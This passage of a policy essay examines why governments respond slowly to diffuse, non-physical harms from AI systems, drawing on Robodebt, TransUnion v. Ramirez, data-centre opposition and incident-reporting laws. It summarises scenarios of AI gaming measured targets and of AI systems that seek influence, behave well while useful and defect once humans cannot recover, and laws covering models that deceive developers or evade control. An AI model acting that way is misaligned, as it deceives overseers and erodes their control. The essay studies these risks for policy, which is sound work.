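Evidence still matters in these disputes. Investigators found that the driver in Katy, Texas, had overridden Tesla's software, although a story about a runaway car might have suited the company's critics better. But evidence only settles an argument if people accept the body that produces it. The sub-postmasters had accountants' findings in 2013 but still needed a High Court judgment in 2019.

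The explanation of a harm that prevails does not determine the policy either. *Measles, Media and Memory* traced how two American newspapers explained the persistence of measles after a vaccine became available. At first they treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed ignorance and budget cuts, and finally people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associated the last kind of explanation with conservative politics, but over the same period vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role.

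### When the state has to stop itself

These arguments are especially awkward when a government runs the system, because it has to find itself at fault, often using evidence that only its own officials hold, and then pay compensation.

A government can stop its own system faster than it can stop anyone else's, because it needs no permit hearing and no proof of a defect. England did so in four days and Michigan in months. Australia had the same power but stood to lose much more by stopping.

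Richards and colleagues found very little response to incidents in which a public body used AI from a known supplier. They describe one response, connected with two incidents, in which Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The lack of debate worried the researchers because people may come to accept such harms as normal.

Who ran the systems also complicates the comparison of delays. Private companies ran them in all six cases of physical harm or risk, while governments or government-owned companies ran them in all five non-physical cases with a measurable delay. The longer median delay in the non-physical cases may therefore mean that governments neglect non-physical harm, or that they are slower to stop themselves than to stop a company, and the table does not show which.

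### Which injuries count in court

When an agency does not act, people can sometimes sue, but U.S. federal courts make that harder for some non-physical harms. The main recent authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three big U.S. credit bureaus, offered businesses a service that checked their customers against a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, using only first and last names.

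In February 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name matched one on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar false alerts. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or about $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

Congress had allowed consumers to sue over wilful violations of the credit reporting law without proving a financial loss. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a violation alone was not enough to sue in federal court. Each person also had to show a "concrete" harm, meaning one closely related to harms that American courts have traditionally recognised. These include physical injury, loss of money and some intangible harms, such as damage to reputation.

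TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 people to businesses, so the Court accepted that their reputations had suffered. The other 6,332 people, or 77 percent, were otherwise in the same position, but they could not sue over the company's careless procedures because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business during the period in question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared an unsent report to an insulting letter left in its author's drawer.

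The ruling therefore separates harm that has already had an outward effect from harm that has not, rather than physical from non-physical harm. Even so, a physical injury nearly always passes the test, while a wrong entry in a database often fails it until someone uses the entry.

Solove and Citron (2021) argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the majority misunderstood how a false record hurts people. Someone who learns that their credit file links them to terrorism may sensibly stop applying for loans or jobs until the company corrects it. They lose opportunities even if no business reads the file, so they have no rejection to show a judge. The label would also distress any reasonable person.

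*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022), by the same two law professors, makes a broader argument. A privacy violation often does a little harm to each of millions of people, who may feel only anxious or annoyed. Courts judge harm one person at a time and favour physical and financial injuries that happen immediately, so they may dismiss every claim even when the total harm is large. Agencies cannot make up for this because they have the staff to bring only a handful of cases a year, so legislatures let individuals sue to fill the gap.

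Citron and Solove propose that courts ask what a lawsuit is for before they demand proof of harm. If its purpose is to deter companies from breaking the law, the size of each person's loss matters less. The main objection is that this could produce enormous awards for trivial faults, because fixed damages multiplied by a large class can bear little relation to the injury. The 8,185 people suing TransUnion, for example, also complained about the format of its letters, and the Court found that only Ramirez had shown any harm from that. But a legislature can limit such awards by lowering the amount per person or capping the total.

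TransUnion does not explain most of the delays in the table, because several cases arose in other countries and the people MiDAS accused had lost money, which counts as concrete harm. The ruling matters most for a case like SyRI, whose challengers did not have to prove that it had ruined anyone. An American federal court might have refused to hear a similar claim, though state courts generally do not apply the same rule.

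Liability also influences which risks companies tell investors about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the American securities regulator. The companies had warned about the relevant type of risk in 67 percent of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but in 2 percent of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to democratic processes or the supply of reliable news.

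The researchers' explanation is that nobody in particular can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. Companies did disclose some risks of discrimination and privacy violations, which are also non-physical harms but ones for which victims can seek redress. That suggests whether someone can hold the company to account matters more than whether the harm is physical.

### The evidence against the asymmetry

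The childcare benefits scandal helped to end a Dutch cabinet, while no injury caused by a driverless car has brought down a government. This is evidence against the view that visible physical harm always produces the stronger response. The size of the harm partly explains the difference, since the scandal affected tens of thousands of families and the Cruise crash injured one woman. The response also came more than two years after the press exposed the scandal, and the same four parties returned to power. The case fits the weaker claim that diffuse harms take longer to draw a response but can eventually draw a very large one.

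The EU's AI Act is a harder counterexample. Its final list of high-risk uses, like the one in the 2021 proposal, mostly concerns rights and opportunities, in areas such as employment, policing and migration. Critical infrastructure is the main entry about physical safety.

Two things limit how much this proves. The act also treats AI in products such as medical devices and machinery as high-risk, separately from that list. And the rules for the listed uses have been slow to take effect. The act became law in 2024 and these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

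The act may not suit these harms well. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that the draft borrowed its structure from product-safety law. Such regulation works best when officials can measure a risk, and it usually tries to make a technology safe enough to use without asking whether anyone should use it. It also rarely compensates the people harmed. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, finds that American, European and Japanese rules either overlook some algorithmic harms or fail to consider how small ones add up. Still, the act is binding, and it shows that governments sometimes regulate AI without waiting for an accident.

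The third objection concerns ordinary traffic, which kills about 40,000 people a year on American roads, or roughly 110 a day. Kingdon observed that a plane crash killing 200 people gets more attention than 200 car accidents. Road deaths reach 200 about every two days, but Congress does not hold an emergency hearing each time.

Road deaths are a serious problem for the view that physical harm attracts attention by itself. They fit the asymmetry if it is mainly between visible and diffuse harm, because the deaths happen separately and people have come to expect them. The weak reaction is also partly misleading, since a new death usually leads to no new law because governments already require driving licences, seat belts and crash tests. However, those laws have not brought the toll close to zero, and a technology that killed 40,000 people in its first year would surely face a stronger reaction.

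### Data centres as a further test

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, offer a plainly visible test case without a crash or an injured victim. According to the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, one complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, takes one minute and 42 seconds to pass at 70 miles an hour, which makes it about two miles long. Neighbours hear it hum and rattle. But most of the harm is non-physical, because noise, a changed landscape and higher electricity bills are not injuries or damage to property.

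These buildings cause political trouble even though they injure few people, which suggests that injuries aren't the only thing that moves policy. Gradient Flow puts opposition at close to 70 percent, including among people with no project nearby, though it does not name the poll. Environmental campaigners, labour activists, social conservatives and people worried about AI safety all oppose the projects. Many of them object to job losses or to a few companies' power over AI, neither of which they can see directly. A building gives people with these diffuse complaints a specific site to oppose and a public meeting where they can raise them.

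Local authorities can also often block a data centre by refusing to rezone the land, a power that hardly any agency has over AI models. Some have used this power, including the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, which in August 2025 stopped accepting new data centres for a year. This fits the view that fast responses happen because authorities already have the power to act.

An authority needs enough money to defend its decision in court as well as the legal right to make it. Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to keep fighting a much richer opponent.

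Local officials also have reasons to approve these projects. Microsoft was expected to pay Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026, or about $700 for each of its 28,000 residents. Construction can provide some 500 well-paid jobs for several years. A local ban may only send the project to another town or country, so it is a weak way to influence AI itself. Opposition can still benefit residents. Developers used to ask for tax breaks, and some officials now think they can refuse these and demand more for their communities.

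### What fourteen cases can show

A few cases are enough to disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The exam grades and the Tesla crashes disprove such a rule about physical injury, and Robodebt disproves one about a traceable cause.

We cannot tell from these cases how much each factor contributes. Six factors, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only 14 cases, and several resemble each other. The robotaxi cases all combine physical danger, a sudden event and a state with the power to act, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most. All 14 cases were also included because they became well known.

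Researchers could learn more by taking every incident in a database, recording who had the power to stop the system, and following each incident until someone used that power or a fixed number of years had passed. They would especially need two kinds of case that the table lacks. One is non-physical harm caused by a private company that a regulator could suspend at once, such as a licensed lender whose software wrongly rejects thousands of people. The other is physical harm caused by a system the government runs itself, such as software in a public hospital that sends seriously ill patients home.

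## What this implies for gradual and non-physical harms from advanced AI

If hospital software sent seriously ill patients home, someone could count them. Some AI researchers expect a harm that would be much harder to count, in which people slowly lose influence over their economies and governments while each AI system does roughly what its users ask. There would be no crash or wrongful bill, and perhaps no injury until very late.

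### Three accounts of slow failure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, gave an early account of gradual harm from AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts with the problem that what people want is often hard to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented. In his scenario, AI that learns by trial and error becomes very good at improving the measured number. Police forces end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures, so people feel safe whether or not they are. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex to correct.

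Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In the second half of the essay, he describes how it may end in sudden catastrophe. Some AI systems come to seek influence, behave well while that is useful to them, and stop behaving well once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two routes to human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock makes them collapse.

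*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually disempower people even if there is no final shock and no AI seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. For more than a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to labour. A government that relies on workers' taxes has to keep workers reasonably content, and would have less reason to if its revenue came from AI companies instead.

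In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich or get richer but decide less and less. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. All three accounts are arguments about incentives, and none measures how far such a process has already gone.

### How the process could escape attention

Suppose firms start letting AI choose their suppliers, staff and investments. People could lose a great deal of influence without anything happening that meets Birkland's conditions for a focusing event:

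1. One firm hands over a type of decision because AI makes it faster or better. Its competitors do the same or lose business. This is neither sudden nor rare.
2. The early results are good. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong economic growth to mask the change, so there is no obvious harm to report.
3. What people lose is leverage. A strike matters less to a firm that can manage without the strikers. Almost everyone loses a little, so there is no definable group of victims.
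4. The figures that officials watch keep improving, partly because the AI systems are pursuing those figures. Officials and the public never learn at the same time that something is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure.
5. By the time many people object, they can no longer go back. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them from trying.

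Kasirzadeh's route to collapse would produce visible events along the way, such as cyberattacks, but governments may respond to each one separately. For example, Australia's plan to make AI companies report intrusions quickly addresses the Medicare breach but not the country's growing dependence on AI agents. Everyone would notice the final collapse, but too late to help.

### Would people notice in time?

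A slow process also gives people time to notice it and push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes matters worse in their scenarios but none that slows the process. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little organised opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

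Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Depositors can ruin a sound bank because they fear it will fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could change the future in ways that extrapolating from steady trends would miss.

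The opposition to data centres supports him, since people with diffuse worries about jobs and corporate power have already found something physical to oppose. The history of the ozone layer does too. In 1974 chemists proposed that common industrial chemicals were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them, though the damage was gradual and invisible to the naked eye.

But people can notice a harm without being able to correct it. Australian newspapers exposed Robodebt's central error almost three years before a court ruled on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process causing the harm would also weaken people's means of correcting it, such as votes, strikes, taxes and protest. The thinning ozone layer, by contrast, never made it harder for governments to ban the chemicals that caused it. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly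 directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind.

The disagreement is therefore about whether opposition would grow faster than people's leverage declined. Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios leave out much of politics, which makes their endings less certain. He shows that opposition is likely, but he doesn't show that it would succeed.

### The hope for a warning shot

Many people in AI policy expect a warning shot, meaning a limited AI disaster that persuades governments to act before a larger one. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is an encouraging precedent. In July 1962, the American senator Estes Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

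The public learned that a company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors while its application for approval was pending. About 20,000 patients had received them, including at least 207 pregnant women. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, counts 17 American infants born with deformities linked to the drug. Both houses of Congress passed the law unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

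But Kefauver already had a bill, the FDA already existed, and the cause was a single product that the agency could keep off the market. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, looked for similar conditions in international cases. It concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to a treaty when:

- an established institution can bring countries together;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
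- governments' interests are aligned;
- a solution is ready.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to two binding conventions within five months, because fallout had crossed Europe and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft them. The 2011 Fukushima disaster had the same maximum severity rating but produced only a non-binding plan. The Option Space presents its list as a rough map, and it selected well-known cases, so it cannot show how often warnings are ignored. AI currently lacks most of these conditions. The cause of an AI harm might also be unclear, as it was in the outages of November 2026.

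A warning can also push governments the wrong way. The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957, and *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how the United States sped up its own research in response. The National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. A frightening demonstration of a rival's AI could likewise lead a government to speed up its own AI research.

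Christiano suggests that if people fix small AI failures promptly, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would prompt a stronger response. Small failures are still worth fixing, but this possibility is a reason not to make policy depend on a disaster.

A warning shot also has to resemble the danger it warns about. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, people would become alert to rogue agents. They would learn little about the danger of governments no longer needing their citizens' taxes, and rules passed in response to the outage might not address it.

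### When a disaster does not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a warning shot alone would not stop a race to build AI that can do all human intellectual work. In the model, two rivals decide when to deploy such a system. The winner gains *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *p*. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer damage *D*, regardless of who deployed it. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

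- for the leader, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*;
- for the follower, −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Suppose *V* is 20, *I* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *D* is 100. The leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. If they raise their estimate of *D* to 200 after a disaster, the leader expects to lose 34 and the follower 40. Leading is still better by 6, so they keep racing.

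This result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy the system anyway. If both rivals could reliably hold back, neither would lose anything, and a larger *D* would give them more reason to do so. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 RAND model of the period before a race starts, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation can be stable when the danger is great enough.

The effect of a disaster also depends on what people learn from it. If it lowers both rivals' estimate of *p* from 0.8 to 0.4 while *D* stays at 100, the leader expects to lose 62 and the follower 60, so neither wants to go first. But Tan notes that a warning could speed up the race if each rival thinks its own system is safer than the other's.

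Tan concludes that a disaster would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require developers to deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, or they could require the winner to share its gains. Tan's model uses no data on real companies or governments, and its winner-takes-all assumption may be too strong. Still, Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary competition, where a firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

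### What the law counts as an incident

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, without waiting for a disaster, but these laws define harm largely in terms of disasters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, addresses risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure "more than 50 people", or destroy property worth over $1 billion. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the harm must arise "from a single incident".

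The model must also have done something on a short list, which includes helping to create weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the incidents that companies must report under the main laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

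| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people), or any death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model | Any death or serious harm to a person's health |
| Money or property | More than $1 billion in damage from one incident | "Serious harm to property", with no figure |
| Infrastructure | Only if it leads to one of the harms above | Serious and irreversible disruption |
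| Fundamental rights | Not included | Included |
| Risk without harm | A model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Not included |
| Usual deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure |

Robodebt would not have counted under California or New York law. The Australian government cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts, but it had used simple software to demand the money. Even if a frontier model had done the work, the scheme would be hard to call a single incident because the government sent the demands one letter at a time. The Medicare intrusion would have counted only if it had hurt someone or if the agent had dangerously deceived OpenAI.

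The EU AI Act reaches further because its definition of a serious incident includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", with no minimum number of victims. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and the act treats systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. A self-learning model that discriminated by nationality, like the Dutch one, would probably fall under these rules.

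Robodebt might still fall outside the duty, because the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging of annual income is such a rule. The duty also depends on the provider recognising the infringement, and Australian ministers insisted for years that the debts were lawful.

None of these definitions would cover a slow loss of human control. In SB 53, "loss of control" means losing control of a model, and it counts only if it causes death or injury. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people as a whole could lose influence even if every model stays under its operator's control. The European rights provision might cover individual abuses during that process, but a citizen's vote could gradually matter less without any specific infringement of their rights.

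The narrow American definitions have a reasonable purpose. Legislators wrote them for catastrophes, and other laws cover discrimination, privacy and benefits. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage reporting or overwhelm an agency with poor data. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm one model does to many people as an unsolved problem.

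### Counting harm and acting on the count

Routine measurement could make some diffuse harms visible without a disaster, as mandatory crash reports did for driver-assistance systems in the United States. Gailmard and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, with mandatory reports for a few types of severe event and voluntary reports for lesser harms.

Reports alone would miss people who, like many Dutch parents, do not know that software harmed them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whole societies. Statisticians could track the share of GDP that goes to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how complicated laws have become.

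The main objection, from Christiano's essay, is that organisations learn to improve a number without improving what it stands for. A company could have a manager approve every AI decision without reading it, then report that humans had made them all. Surveys by an independent statistics office would be harder to manipulate than companies' own reports, but they could not remove the problem.

A government could also set in advance the threshold at which it will act. American regulators opened their second major Autopilot investigation after eleven crashes at emergency scenes, but no rule specified how many crashes should trigger one. A rule for benefit systems might suspend automatic debts whenever independent reviewers overturn more than a tenth of a sample. Michigan eventually reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that its software had made alone, so such a rule would have stopped the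 system after the first sample was reviewed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development before there is the political will to use them. This fits the robotaxi cases, where California could act within days because it already had the power to do so.

It is hard to know where to set a threshold. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route depends on societies crossing critical points, but she leaves it to other research to determine where those points lie. An arbitrary threshold can also do harm, as the Dutch tax authority's €3,000 threshold for presuming serious wrongdoing did. Thresholds are therefore easier to justify for errors that reviewers can check than for a loss of influence that nobody yet knows how to measure.

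### Investigators, auditors and appeals

A permanent investigator for AI could establish causes that companies and ministers would rather dispute. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission began work within days. It identified the failed seal and found that NASA had ignored engineers' warnings, and the shuttles were grounded for more than two years (Pike, 2025, *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?*). The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash likewise looked beyond the distracted driver to Uber's design and Arizona's oversight.

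But the NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, and an AI investigator might have the same weakness. Accident investigators also usually start work only after an accident. To help with gradual harm, an AI investigator would need the power to study a worrying trend before anyone had died and the right to see companies' and agencies' records.

Random audits can find errors without an accident or a complaint. If auditors had checked a random 100 of the 40,000 fraud findings that Michigan's software made alone, they would probably have found between 78 and 92 errors. Small samples often miss rare errors, however. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about nine times in ten.

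Audits cost money that many agencies lack. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. A more serious problem is that auditors usually check only whether a decision followed the rules. Until 2019, Dutch courts accepted the rule that turned small shortfalls into huge debts, so auditors could have approved most of those debts. Auditors would also need to ask whether the outcome was fair.

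A right to appeal can catch errors that a sample misses, but only if each successful appeal changes how the system treats everyone else. Australian tribunal members cancelled Robodebt debts for years while the government kept issuing new ones. Publishing the tribunal's decisions, and requiring the agency to suspend a method after it lost a set number of appeals, would have prevented much of this.

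### Suing over small losses

People who have each lost a small amount rarely sue alone, because a lawyer would cost more than they could recover. A collective claim lets them share the cost. Robodebt's victims won compensation this way, on top of their refunds.

The main objection is again the risk of huge awards for trivial faults. Legislators can cap awards, but legal costs are harder to avoid, and they consumed much of the Post Office's 2019 settlement with its sub-postmasters. Legislators can also write a law that gives individuals no right to sue under it. IRMI explains that the RAISE Act does this and leaves enforcement to New York's attorney general.

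Collective claims work well for wrongful debts, because each person has a bill and someone to sue. They do little for gradual disempowerment, where nobody can say how much influence they have lost or which company is responsible. Tan's deposit might work better against AI developers, because a company would forfeit it for deploying an uncertified system, even if nobody could prove a loss.

### When a rule fits the wrong danger

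All these remedies give governments more reasons to intervene, and some interventions will be mistakes. A strong response to a visible danger can add to a diffuse one. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012, according to The Option Space. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, which favours regulating AI, describes the rules that followed Chernobyl as excessively strict. Where coal plants supplied power instead of nuclear ones, air pollution killed people nobody can identify.

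Critics say the thalidomide law did similar harm. Thalidomide was unsafe, but Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. A 1974 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, cited by Econlib, found that the number of effective new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 in the decade after it. This comparison doesn't prove that the law caused the whole decline. But patients who went without a useful drug would not have known it, while the injuries to babies were widely known.

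In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects the same trouble with AI. He argues that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever already angers voters, and the policy details suffer. He would rather have experts and companies settle technical rules quietly before then. He admits that this delays the public's say. The welfare cases make that delay more concerning, because officials kept Robodebt's legal problems out of public view for years without becoming more careful.

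A different risk is that rules against a harm nobody has seen may be based on wrong evidence. AEI, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that risk rules for AI assume regulators already know the consequences and can quantify them. If they can't, the rules may delay benefits and give people a false sense of security. This applies to gradual disempowerment, because there is a plausible argument that it could happen but no accepted way to measure it yet.

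Weak evidence of a harm is a stronger reason to reject some remedies than others. A ban on delegating decisions to AI could sacrifice large benefits to prevent a harm that might never happen. Requiring agencies to publish how many decisions they automate, and how many of those they later reverse, would have much smaller downsides if the fear proved unfounded. It would also produce some of the evidence needed to justify a stricter rule.
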